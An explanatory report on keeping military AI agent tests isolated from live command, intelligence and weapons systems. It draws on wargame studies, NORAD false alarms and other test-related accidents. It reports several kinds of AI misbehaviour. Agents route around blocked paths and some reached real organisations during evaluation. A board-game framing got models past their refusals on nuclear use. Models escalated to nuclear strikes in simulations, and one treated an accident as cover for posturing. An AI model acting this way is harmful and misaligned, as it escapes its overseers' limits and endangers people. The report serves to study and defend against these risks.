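# Isolating Military AI Evaluation Environments from Command, Intelligence and Weapons Systems

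## What is an evaluation environment for military AI agents, and what is it separated from?

An evaluation environment is the collection of computers, data, simulated systems and equipment in which people test an AI system. Programmers have long tested new software on copies of the systems their customers rely on, so that a faulty update breaks only the copy, and armed forces do the same. They now want to test AI agents, a less familiar kind of software that carries out a task over many steps and can change things in other systems as it goes. Nobody can test an agent properly without letting it act, so testers have to make sure that its actions affect only things that belong to the test.

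### Chatbots, agents and military agents

A military agent is an AI system that pursues a military task using tools, data sources or equipment. A chatbot, by contrast, replies to a person's messages. It may run a search to do so, but it produces text, and usually nothing further happens until somebody acts on that text. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes an agent as a large language model connected to external tools, data sources, a memory and a planning workflow. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it. The model produces a request to use a tool, such as searching a database or changing a record. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then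 produces the next request. This repeats until the task ends or the agent reaches a limit. No human has to approve the intermediate steps unless the designers require it.

Many military agents do office work. The US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) gives its staff a tool for building agents that draft after-action reports or analyse financial data, according to the department's *Launch of Agent Designer*. Cameron Stanley (2026), the department's chief digital and AI officer, told a House of Representatives subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* that more than 60,000 agents had been deployed through the department's general AI platform.

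Others are closer to operations. Engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, built a team of three agents for planning flights, in which one manages, one searches a knowledge base and one generates the flight path. DefenseScoop reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) that Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of agents.

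### Agent Network

The most important example here is Agent Network, which the Department of War launched on 25 June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds, according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Perez reported for the trade outlet MeriTalk that the first uses are military decision-making and "predictive targeting", with agents recommending courses of action. Pacific Command, Southern Command and European Command, which each direct US forces in one region, are partners in the project. The companies with leading roles are Palantir, which makes the command software the project builds on, and Lumbra, which supplies "orchestration", meaning software that coordinates agents.

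The Department of War said that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The strategy memo that created the project had described a broader scope, with agents used for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (Department of War, 2026). The kill chain is the sequence that runs from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The two statements can both be true, since an agent can prepare every step of a strike and leave the decision to a person.

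But the person decides late in that sequence, after the agent has queried databases and perhaps written to them. A mistake at that stage can do damage that a commander's veto over strikes would not prevent. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* mentions a private company whose agent wiped a live production database.

Agent Network runs on a live system, the Maven Smart System, which is Palantir's platform for intelligence and targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that in 2024 the version at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. In one interface, a user can pick a target that an AI model has detected, compare the aircraft or other weapons available, order the strike and watch the effects. Stanley put its users at more than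 50,000, from operators in the field up to the President.

In its launch announcement, the department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network, but it did not describe where the testing would take place or how it would be separated from Maven. Other department statements suggest less separation. The January memo listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to be eliminated where they slow down experiments and fielding, and Stanley said the military offers its industrial partners the ability to "test and refine systems in live environments". "Live environments" could equally mean field exercises or operations, but the public record is not enough to assume that Agent Network's tests run on disconnected machines.

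### The parts of an evaluation environment

A civilian example shows the usual construction. For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, researchers ran nine models through test tasks and collected 6,390 attempts. Each agent worked inside a virtual Linux computer and had five tools, among them a command shell, a Python interpreter and programs for taking compiled software apart. The virtual computer was a sandbox: a restricted computing space, usually made by software, in which an agent runs. (US statute has its own definition of an AI sandbox.)

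The first two parts are the model and the software that gives it tools. The software deserves as much attention as the model because the tools determine what the agent can access or change. The same model needs different containment with an "update target record" tool than with a "read report" tool. But restricting the tools too tightly spoils the test. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, found that some existing sandboxes could run Python code securely but blocked the agent from the internet or the file system. It built its own, partly because evaluators cannot easily predict which tools an agent will need, or whether it will pursue goals its makers did not intend.

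The next component is the scenario, which consists of the situation, the data and the task. In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's scenario, the task was to produce a continuous flight path within US borders that kept a set distance from nonmilitary airports. Evaluators can check such a path against a map, without using any aircraft. Realism matters even in a case this simple, because a model may recognise that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. The five countries' agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. After several countries tested agents in a joint exercise, the AI Security Institute published lessons that included making tasks and tools realistic, partly so that models would be less likely to notice the simulation.

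The equipment can be simulated or real. Ender's Foundry, another Department of War project, is a simulation environment that uses data from live exercises. Troops at Camp Blanding in Florida used real equipment in January 2026, when they sent four small drones, some carrying explosives, towards a column of inflatable tanks, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*. An evaluation environment can therefore contain working weapons and still be isolated from the command network, while a fully simulated battle is not isolated if its server has an open connection to that network.

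The last part of the environment is the logs. The AI Security Institute says an agent's transcript typically contains the initial instruction, the agent's own commentary, its tool calls and the tools' output. Without these records, evaluators would know that an agent failed but have little idea how. If the logs are stored on a server shared with the operational network, that server connects the test environment to the network.

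### Command, intelligence and weapons systems

A live system is a command, intelligence or weapons system in military use. Command systems carry orders down the chain of command, such as an order to move a battalion, and carry reports and warnings up it, such as a warning of an incoming missile. Intelligence systems direct collection by satellites, drones and listening posts and store the results in databases. These results include target files, which record what each target is, where it is and the evidence for both. Weapons systems guide, arm and fire weapons.

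These are differences of function, and one computer platform can serve several functions at once. In a March 2026 presentation quoted by CSIS, Stanley said that before Maven, people moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. The project was meant to speed up this slow process, but the process also meant that an error in one system could reach the next only if a person transferred it. With detection, target management and strike orders in one interface, a permission setting may be all that separates "the intelligence part" from the rest. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai see a similar, broader shift, with advanced commercial models, cloud infrastructure and operational data becoming connected inside US classified networks.

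### Isolation as a property of paths

An evaluation environment is isolated when there is no path through which a test can affect a live system or an unapproved exchange can take place. A path is any route between two systems, whether direct or through other systems. The boundary is the set of points where the evaluation environment meets anything outside it. A containment failure occurs when actions taken in a test reach people or systems beyond the boundary.

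Isolation can be pictured as a diagram in which each system is a point and an arrow runs from one point to another wherever data or commands can pass. A test is isolated in the outward direction if no chain of arrows leads from any point inside the test to a live system. A test server with no direct link to the target database is still not isolated from it if both exchange files with the same office network.

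Two test ranges could both be called "air-gapped" and have very different exposure, because the term is used inconsistently. An air gap should mean that no network connection exists between two systems. However, IBM's *What is an air gap?* applies the term to physical, logical and cloud-based separation, and describes the last two as less robust. Huntress' *What is Air Gap Security?* also includes "operational air gaps", where some connectivity remains and firewalls and human procedures regulate traffic. Even a true air gap does not close every path, because people still carry data across on USB drives, as Techopedia's *What is an Air Gap?* points out.

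The environment also needs separation in both directions. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, includes a control on separate test environments, under which test activities must not affect operations and operational information must not leak into the test by accident. Outward leaks could carry a false target or the deletion of a record into operational systems. Inward leaks can bring in secret data that the test's operators have no clearance to hold, or live commands that distort the result.

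Inward and outward traffic are hard to separate in practice, because even a "read-only" connection normally sends a query out to get data back. This is why one-way links and cross-domain guards exist. One-way links use hardware that lets data pass in only one direction, and cross-domain guards inspect and filter data passing between networks of different classification. Some inward traffic is deliberate. In shadow testing, evaluators feed an agent live data, but only they receive its outputs, and nobody acts on them. This is compatible with isolation as long as somebody has approved the feed and nothing can return along it.

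Paths come in five main kinds:

- Network paths include cables, radio and any chain of machines that pass traffic along. NIST counts printers, copiers, scanners and sensors among the components whose internal connections an organisation should authorise.
- A shared service is something both sides use, such as a login system, a cloud server or a common database.
- Credentials are passwords, keys and digital tokens. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about keys that several agents share, because whoever holds one can act under a trusted identity.
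- Removable media are disks and drives that somebody carries from one machine to another.
- People can read a result on one screen and type it into another.

NIST takes a similar view in *Managing the Security of Information Exchanges*, which is about protecting the exchange of information, whatever technology carries it.

Separation takes three forms. Physical separation means the two sides share no hardware and no connection. Software separation means they share hardware or a network, and programs such as firewalls and virtual machines keep them apart. Procedural separation means a usable connection exists and people follow rules against using it. NIST's catalogue allows physical or logical separation for test environments, but an organisation that chooses logical separation must determine how strong the mechanism needs to be.

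### A worked example: the targeting agent and the target database

Suppose an armed force is testing an agent that reads drone reports and proposes targets. The reports are invented, and the agent writes its proposals into a copy of the target database. The real database runs on the operational network in the same building. The evaluators want to list everything that could connect the copy to the real database.

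| Path | How it could join the agent to the live database | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct network route | A settings file still holds the live database's address, so the agent's "update record" tool changes real files | Both |
| Route through a third system | The copy refreshes itself from the live database every night, and the synchronisation also runs backwards | Both |
| Radio | A field computer borrowed for the test rejoins the operational network when someone switches it on | Both |
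| Shared service | Test agents and live agents use the same memory store, so a live agent retrieves an invented target and files it | Out |
| Credentials | An access token copied along with the settings is valid for the live database | Both |
| Supplier's connection | A contractor maintains both systems remotely from one laptop | Both |
| Removable media | A disk brings map data in and goes back with test results on it | Both |
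| People | An evaluator with both systems open pastes a proposal into the wrong window | Out |
| Release to service | The agent passes its test and enters live use with its test memory intact | Out |

Some of these are mistakes and others are ordinary conveniences. The nightly refresh, for instance, keeps the copy realistic. Two-way synchronisation is not unusual either. Stanley reported that the department had switched on two-way data sharing for important logistics and personnel datasets. The agent has to be released to service to be useful, so the evaluators have to clear its memory and replace its settings first.

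Several rows describe problems that cause harm only in combination. An agent with both the copied token and a network route to the live database can write to the target files. Without the route, the token does nothing, and the route gives little access if the database requires credentials. A reviewer who checks the firewall and the passwords separately, and finds each tolerable, could miss the combined risk.

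## What harm could a test do through a live connection?

The damage a test could do through an open path depends on which live system the path leads to, and on whether anyone notices that what it sent came from a test before acting on it.

### Command systems

A command system makes forces act on messages, often within minutes. Suppose an agent responds to an invented missile attack by producing a warning for air bases. If the test shares a message service with the live network, the warning can appear on a duty officer's screen in the usual format, and the officer orders aircraft into the air. Commanders can call them back once somebody traces the warning to the test, but by then a rival's radar has detected the take-offs, and the rival's officers have to guess what they mean. The first half of this sequence happened in 1979, when American warning screens showed a test scenario as a Soviet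 attack.

The second half has a parallel in a simulation from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which AI models played the leaders of two nuclear powers. When a player chose a nuclear-level move, the software had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The player learned that this was an accident, but the opponent saw only the move. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Payne built the opponent's ignorance into the rules, so the games don't measure how often a real government would misread an accident. But players who knew that their own move was an accident did not always use that knowledge to calm things down. One wrote that its accident might provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing.

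### Intelligence systems

False data in an intelligence system causes harm more slowly. Suppose a test agent writes an invented missile launcher into a shared target database, and an analyst mentions it in a report. Later, another agent searches for evidence about the launcher and finds both the entry and the report, which look like two independent sources. Two independent sources that are each wrong 10% of the time would both be wrong only 1% of the time, but this report just repeats the entry, so it adds no evidence. If the evaluators then discover their mistake and delete the entry, the analyst's report will still contain the false claim.

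The error can also spread widely. Every US combatant command uses the Maven platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Agents might make such errors harder to spot, because they can come up with an explanation for data that does not fit. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) imagines an agent comparing a drone's count of four vehicles, a patrol's mention of a "small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request that implies a different number of trucks. A conventional system might average or discard the conflicting figures, while the agent could infer that the mismatch is tactically significant. That inference would be useful if all three reports were real, but if one came from a test, the agent would be interpreting a mismatch caused by made-up data.

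Secrets can also leak from the live system into the test. When an agent queries a live intelligence system, the answer goes into its transcript, and the transcript goes to whoever analyses the test. That may include a contractor or the company that supplies the model, and the disclosure cannot be undone. The open-research practice of publishing test data would spread the secrets further. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put all their prompts and about 380,000 model answers online so that others could check the work. This is good practice with invented scenarios, but it would be a serious breach if the data included the results of a live query.

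### Weapons systems

If a test launches a missile that hits a building, nobody can undo the damage the way an administrator can restore a deleted record from a backup. Operators can abort some weapons in flight, but only if they notice in time. A weapon's control software generally checks whether a command is valid, and a test command can pass that check if it uses real message formats and credentials.

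Even without an explosion, a test could do harm by switching on a radar, which reveals its location, or by sending a drone across a border, which can start a diplomatic crisis. Davidovic's main example is Lattice, a command platform from the defence company Anduril, which can assign tasks to the crewed vehicles, drones and autonomous weapons connected to it. Davidovic acknowledges that there is no public evidence that a language model runs Lattice, but she expects language-model agents to take over this kind of work. An agent could then send a drone to get a better view of a truck. It would issue this as a request for information, much like a database search, but the request would move an aircraft.

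### Why agents are riskier to test than ordinary software

A conventional program makes the calls its programmers wrote, so a reviewer can list the addresses it contacts and block the dangerous ones. An agent chooses its own steps and may try another route if one is blocked. This adaptability is valued in live use. Davidovic describes agents that switch sensors when one gives poor data, or change their method of analysis when confidence in a result is low. In a test, the same behaviour can lead an agent to a connection nobody knew existed. In 2026, several agents under evaluation did reach real organisations.

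Evaluators also ask some agents to attack, because they cannot measure whether an agent can break into a network without having it try. If the practice network is connected to a real one, an agent that crosses into the real network may be doing what the test rewards. An agent that defends networks could cross too, because it has to explore a network before defending it.

Evaluators have to repeat their tests because the same model often gives different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked eight models every question five times and found that all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions about escalation. For 24% of these questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Evaluators therefore learn little from a single run, but each additional run is another chance for a rare action to occur. If an action has probability *p*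 in each independent run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An action with a one-in-a-thousand chance per run has a 63% chance of appearing in 1,000 runs and a 99% chance in 5,000. Evaluators do many runs to find such actions, which also makes an open path more dangerous during a large evaluation than during a short demonstration.

Finally, evaluators may remove a model's safeguards, either to learn what it could do in an enemy's hands or because a refusal would end the test early. Sometimes rewording the prompt is enough to remove them. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found that several models refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game. If such a game were connected to a live system, the models might not refuse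 even though their moves could have real effects.

### What agents chose in simulated crises

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early study of agents in simulated crises, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They created a world of eight invented nations and had one language model play all of them for 14 turns. On each turn, the agents chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination. All five models escalated at the start, even in the scenario with no initial conflict, and the escalation often came in sudden jumps.

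GPT-4 never chose a nuclear strike. GPT-4-Base, a version without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose one in about 7% of its actions. It once justified a strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it." The gap probably overstates the effect of removing safeguards alone, since the base model was also worse at following instructions. These models are now very old, but the prompt's design still matters. It told the agents that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation. Evaluators write such prompts to make behaviour more realistic, but if the test had an open path to a live system, the agents' actions could actually have those consequences.

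Payne used newer models and a longer contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games over 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against forces on or near the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

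GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. An evaluator who tested it only in games without a deadline would have badly underestimated how likely it was to use these weapons. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

The rules also rewarded escalation, since the side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. A player that never conceded may therefore have been responding sensibly to the scoring. With only 21 games, the exact percentages are unreliable, but it seems safe to conclude that these models would use nuclear weapons in a game that rewarded it.

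The newer study by Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, points to more restraint. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising. Each question stood alone and offered a fixed set of answers. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers about escalation, but threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. This difference need not be a bias, since real countries have different nuclear doctrines.

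Touchent's scenario was close to the opposite extreme. The model advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. The prompt said the country's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. In English, the launch rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how badly its side was losing. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. A further experiment suggested that the language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question.

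GPT-5.2 took part in these three recent studies. It recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games and launched in all of Touchent's English runs. These rates measure different things, because a model has many chances to choose nuclear use in a game but only one when it answers a single question. Even so, GPT-5.2 clearly has no fixed "nuclear use rate" that would carry over to a real crisis.

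*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) also finds that framing matters, in a simulated dispute over Greenland with eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. All eight escalated more when the prompt primed them with coercion, while an appeal to norms strongly reduced escalation. Escalation here includes harsh rhetoric and economic pressure as well as military moves.

These studies don't show how often a military agent would escalate in real use. Their models chose from menus, whereas an agent with tools can take actions that no researcher listed. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and they warn that a deployed system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the model inside it. The wargame format may also make escalation more likely. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier research in which heavily computerised wargames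 were more likely to lead to nuclear use, possibly because computer models leave out the non-material harms of war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced model will make catastrophically escalatory decisions in military use.

Tests of this kind routinely produce orders that nobody would want a real force to receive, which is reason enough to isolate them. About 20 of Payne's 21 games contained an order to use a tactical nuclear weapon, and this was harmless because the games were not connected to real forces.

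### Would a human stop the harm?

Requiring a person to approve every strike is a real protection, because that person could stop a stray test output from leading to one. There is some evidence that military training strengthens this protection.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) studied automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. They asked 236 US Army cadets at West Point to identify a series of aircraft as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. The cadets then received advice, which they were told came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed that advice and switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public.

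These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the chance of a switch, as estimated with a statistical model, was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets did much better, but they still switched in about one in twelve cases. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. I would put little weight on that figure, because the trial counts suggest that it includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

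A stray test output might be harder to catch than the bad advice in this experiment. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when told it was still in testing. That is sensible if the label is accurate, but a test output that reached a live screen would appear under the trusted live system's name, with nothing to mark it as experimental. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. The experiment was a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit, so it is weak evidence of how tired officers would behave in a war.

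It also could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. These errors matter a great deal here because if a test agent deletes a real warning or removes a hospital from a list of protected sites, no recommendation appears on the screen for anyone to reject.

Human approval also covers fewer actions than the objection assumes. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) distinguishes chatbots that advise people, systems that suggest courses of action but cannot carry them out, and agents with authority to act. Agent Network looks like the second category if we consider only strikes. In the Department of War announcement, Stanley promised to keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision", but that promise does not specify who approves a search, a new database entry or a request for another sensor. Agents that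 scan systems continuously cannot practically wait for a person to approve each query. Davidovic argues that such agents also decide when to consult a human, so the person sees information that the agent has already selected and interpreted.

An armed force could remove some of the risk by requiring approval for every write and every sensor request. But agents would lose much of the speed that makes them attractive, and someone would have to keep up with the requests. A defence intelligence security official told Defense One that tracking how every agent was performing was already a major challenge.

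Human approval is weakest as a safeguard during a test. An evaluator may approve a proposed strike on an invented launcher because the launcher is invented and the test needs to continue. If that approval can reach a real weapon, the evaluator has approved the strike without deciding that anyone should carry it out.

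## What has happened when military tests were mixed with live systems?

Armed forces have mixed tests with live systems several times, and the results include a false nuclear alarm and a death at sea. The best-documented accidents happened at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. None of them involved AI. But the parts that failed were ordinary ones, such as a shared computer, a switch and a plug, and a test of a military AI agent would depend on many of the same things.

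### The false attack of November 1979

In 1979, NORAD was bringing a new computer system called 427M into service. It took in data from satellites and radars and sent warnings to other command posts, including Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based nuclear missiles, and the Pentagon's National Military Command Center. Engineers were still developing 427M and tested software on the same installation that carried real warnings. On 9 November, data from a test scenario entered the live warning computers, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an investigation by GAO, Congress's auditors.

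The screens showed a mass attack, and the system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Ten fighters took off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, also took off, without President Carter or the defence secretary on board. These details come from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary.

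In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, an explanation that the defence secretary, Harold Brown, had written for Carter. According to Brown, NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but US radars were working normally and detected none, and neither did the satellites that watch for launches. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly rather than through NORAD's computers, so officers there noticed the mismatch within a minute. A conference of senior officers judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes and says test data reached the live side for three of them. A later National Security Archive posting says the screens showed 1,400 missiles in total.

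Accounts also differ on how far the alert went. Brown said that the military activated no nuclear-armed aircraft and did not raise the alert level of any nuclear forces. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, says that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown had an obvious interest in reassuring the president, but he wrote within two weeks of the event and had the military's reports. Kimball cites no source for his claim, so Brown's version is more likely to be right.

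### Was it the wrong tape?

Newspapers reported at the time, based on Pentagon briefings, that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape by mistake. A similar account was still circulating on the fortieth anniversary, when UPI (2019) wrote that NORAD's systems had registered a missile launch drill as a real attack.

Engineers were testing the 427M computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and its output somehow moved to the regular warning display. The National Security Archive calls the story that someone loaded the wrong tape a distortion. A recording does seem to have existed, since the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) told NATO allies that part of a recorded test scenario had gone outside NORAD headquarters. But these records contain no evidence that anyone loaded the wrong one.

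NORAD's investigators never found out exactly what happened, despite working on the problem for four months and running a final test on 14 February 1980. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that they could not reproduce the exact way a device called the Message Generator Recorder had failed. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. At the White House, Brzezinski's deputy David Aaron wrote on the covering note to Brown's memo that "It is not possible to figure out what happened", according to the State Department's *National Security Policy*, a documentary history.

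If an operator had loaded the wrong tape, better labels and training might have been enough to prevent a repeat. But if test data can reach live screens in a way that experts can't reproduce after four months, removing the connection altogether is safer.

### The off-site test facility

NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for testing. According to a message that the National Security Archive published, its officers later told Senator Gary Hart that they had recommended an "isolated" system, but the request had failed for "lack of funds".

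Brown's first remedy was a rule against connecting the test computer to the main system without coordinating in advance and warning everyone concerned. He told Carter that this eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. That was too confident, because the computers could still be connected and people could still make mistakes while using the connection.

NORAD's lasting remedy was a second installation, a $16 million off-site facility in Colorado Springs that worked like the 427M system in Cheyenne Mountain. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), described it as "electrically and physically separated" from the Cheyenne Mountain complex. The Pentagon and the procurement authorities approved it in less than two months, instead of the usual 12 to 18. It began limited work on 29 September 1980, almost 11 months after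 the false attack warning. Engineers could then stress-test new software without touching the live system, and GAO concluded that this type of false alert should not recur.

### The Soviet reaction

The Soviet leadership almost certainly read about the accident in the American press, but it is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had already detected the alert. Leonid Brezhnev's complaint was an oral message, though it is sometimes described as a letter. The Soviet ambassador delivered it on 13 November, and Secretary of State Vance (1979) told Carter about it that day. Brezhnev said that a false signal of nuclear attack was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and that such errors had to be ruled out completely. He was also alarmed by reports that nobody had told Carter about the alert. Carter seems to have shared that concern, since he wrote on Brown's memo that the mistake "should have been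 reported to me immediately".

Odom (1979), in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed Brezhnev's message as the start of a propaganda campaign ahead of a NATO decision on new missiles in Europe. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the United States could hardly fault the Soviets for worrying. He wrote that false alerts of this kind were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. The United States nevertheless called the message "inaccurate and unacceptable" in its reply, and the Soviets also complained about the reply.

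The allies did not get an entirely accurate account either. The State Department's telegram said the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but there was none, according to the political scientist Scott Sagan, whose research the National Security Archive cites.

### Two more errors in March 1980

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a set of Pentagon memos, describes two cases on consecutive days in which test data got out despite advance warning.

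On 5 March, engineers were testing PAVE PAWS West, a new radar site for detecting submarine-launched missiles. Two simulations went well, but during a third the site's computer treated one simulated target as real and sent the information to NORAD, which called a conference about a minute later. Officers immediately recognised the error. The memo stresses that the site was not yet operational, but its data could still reach the people who would have to respond to an attack.

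The test on 6 March was more elaborate, and the organisers had taken more precautions. They had notified everyone 72 hours ahead, switched on warning lights at NORAD and kept a voice line open between the participants. But an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and test data went out as real. According to one memo, the operator was at fault, but according to the other, someone at Buckley, the American end of the link, gave the wrong order.

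No forces reacted on either day. The precautions helped the participants recognise the second error quickly, but they didn't prevent it.

### How a line check became an attack warning

In June 1980, a faulty chip caused false alarms because NORAD tested its communication lines with messages in the same format as a real attack warning. NORAD constantly sent these messages to the other command posts, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June, the chip, which was in the equipment that assembled the messages, began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. "000" could become "002" or "200", which turned a routine check into a report of an attack.

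At 2:26 a.m. Eastern time, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. When Strategic Air Command called NORAD, staff there had no sign of any missiles. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, explains that NORAD's display received its data by a different route. NORAD also had no screen showing what it was sending to everyone else.

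Officers at the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different posts were receiving different numbers. Pacific Command's airborne command post still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Its launch was part of the threat conference procedure, which was already under way.

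NORAD then tried to find the faulty part by running its system in the same configuration as on 3 June. On 6 June the error returned, false counts went out to the command posts, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD had installed a software change to catch a repeat, but the change did not identify the error immediately.

Brown told Carter that, unlike the November alarm, the June incidents could not be traced to improper test procedures. That is fair for 3 June but too generous for 6 June, when NORAD was trying to reproduce a fault on a system still connected to the nuclear forces. The off-site facility opened almost four months later.

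NORAD afterwards replaced the line-check message with an ordinary communications test message that had no space for missile numbers. It also added a display that showed what the other posts were receiving and software that checked outgoing messages against the original data. The Joint Chiefs told commanders not to move forces or raise their readiness on computer-generated warnings unless sensor data confirmed them, according to a Pacific Command history released through the National Security Archive.

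### When did Brzezinski get the 3 a.m. call?

The most famous anecdote about the November false alarm is probably about the one in June. Robert Gates, who worked for the National Security Council and later became defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Odom then called back and raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had not reported any launches.

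The National Security Archive's 2012 account placed the call on 9 November 1979. Kimball's essay, revised in 2020 after more documents were released, dates the call to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better. That alarm began at 2:26 a.m., and Strategic Air Command's display later showed 2,020 missiles, much closer to Gates's figure than the 1,400 reported for November. Odom also wrote of the June conference call that he had "monitored the call last night". But Kimball still blames the alarm on software that simulated an attack, which was the cause of the November alarm.

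### Accidents in Taiwan, Hawaii and India

NORAD's officers had several minutes to check a warning against other evidence before doing anything irreversible, but a missile crew has no time for such checks once the motor has fired.

On 1 July 2016, the Taiwanese navy ship *Chin Chiang* accidentally fired a Hsiung Feng III supersonic anti-ship missile during a drill at its base in southern Taiwan. The missile flew about 75 kilometres toward China and hit a Taiwanese fishing boat, killing the captain and injuring three crew members. The navy said that a petty officer had run through the launch procedure with the weapon system in combat mode instead of training mode, as Reuters and other news agencies reported. The same console controlled both the drill and the live missile in the launcher.

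On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency, a civilian body, warned the public by phone, television and radio that a ballistic missile was on its way. According to a US Federal Communications Commission report published that April, a supervisor had started an unannounced drill during a shift change by playing a recorded message to the staff on duty. The recording included both the word "exercise" and the phrase "this is not a drill". One officer, who said he had believed the attack was real, sent the live alert.

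The agency's software gave him little reason to stop. Staff sent test alerts and live alerts from the same program, which showed the same confirmation prompt for both. No second person had to approve the message. The agency had no correction ready and took 38 minutes to send one to people's phones. The public had no radar data to check the alert against, so many people took shelter and said goodbye to their families.

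On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, a fellow nuclear-armed state. It landed near the town of Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside the border, and killed nobody. India's defence ministry at first blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. In August, the Indian Air Force announced that its court of inquiry had found departures from standard procedure, and the government dismissed three officers.

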